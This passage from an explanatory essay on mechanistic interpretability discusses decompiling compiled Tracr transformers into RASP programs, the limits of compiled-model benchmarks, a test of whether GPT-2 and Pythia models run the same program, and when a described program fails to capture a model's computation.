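Learned methods could depend on compiled weights in less obvious ways. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model on about 533,000 pairs of compiled weights and RASP programs. Given the weights of 1,000 new compiled models, it wrote a program that behaved like the original for 73% of them. They caution that compiled weights are mostly zeros, while gradient descent produces dense, unstructured weights. Their result is therefore little evidence that the method would work on trained models.

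Lindner and colleagues treat tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues take a similar view of *InterpBench*, whose models are small and each run only one algorithm. Failing on such a model is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, particularly for claims about layers, because each step in these models is held in its assigned place.

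A better test would include models in which the correct answer for a step is a set of layers. Researchers could build them by editing a compiled model so that several MLPs each write part of one variable. They could vary the number of parts, make them unequal, or add a backup that works only when another component fails. The test should score a method on whether it recovers the whole set and the order of the steps, because scoring it on a single layer would reward an arbitrary choice.

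### Why a program can outlast its layer labels

A program specifies which results each operation uses, but not which layer performs it. Even a compiler can choose among several layers for many steps. If a trained model spreads a step over several layers, assigning that step to a single layer is wrong, but the program can still be correct. In the four-layer example, "check for x, then use the result" correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the variable after layer 5, even though no single layer performs the check.

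A program can also stay the same while the architecture changes. Sun and Toneva developed a test for whether two models run the same program that doesn't require identifying the program first. They create variants of each model by changing components that do not affect the task. If a measure of similarity between internal states does not distinguish one model's variants from the other's, the two models get a high score, up to a maximum of 1.

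They calibrated the test on their six programs for recognising permutations, using 100 trained variants of each. Variants of the same program scored high. The four programs that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 against the two that look for duplicates.

They then tested pretrained models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were equivalent under the test. This agrees with earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who found the same algorithm in Pythia models of different sizes, although the larger ones used more components to run it.

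We would expect this if a program can still work when spread over more of the network. The evidence is not conclusive, because models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their internal states similar. Two pairs of models from different families also scored unexpectedly high on the test.

### What would make the program wrong as well

The defence holds only if the program correctly describes which steps depend on which. A model that has only memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin" does not run the program "find the state, then find its capital", even if a decoder can read "Texas" from its residual stream.

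The next step might also use the variable in a way that the program does not describe. Layer 8 in the example responds the same way to a signal of 0.75 as to a signal of 1, so a yes-or-no variable is accurate. If its output were proportional to the signal, deleting one layer would weaken the answer by a quarter, and the program would need a numerical variable. If different later layers responded to different parts of the signal, no single variable would predict all the effects.

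Several programs can also contribute to one answer, as the two-step route and the shortcut did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In such cases, neither program alone predicts the full effect of a swap, though a longer program containing both could.

Some models may have no short program. Attempts to decompile small models to RASP usually failed on models that could not handle inputs longer than those in their training data, which suggests that these models compute in a more entangled way. Researchers can always make a program fit better by adding variables, exceptions and separate routes for different inputs. A program with a separate rule for every tested input would reproduce all the test results but would not predict the effect of a new input or swap.
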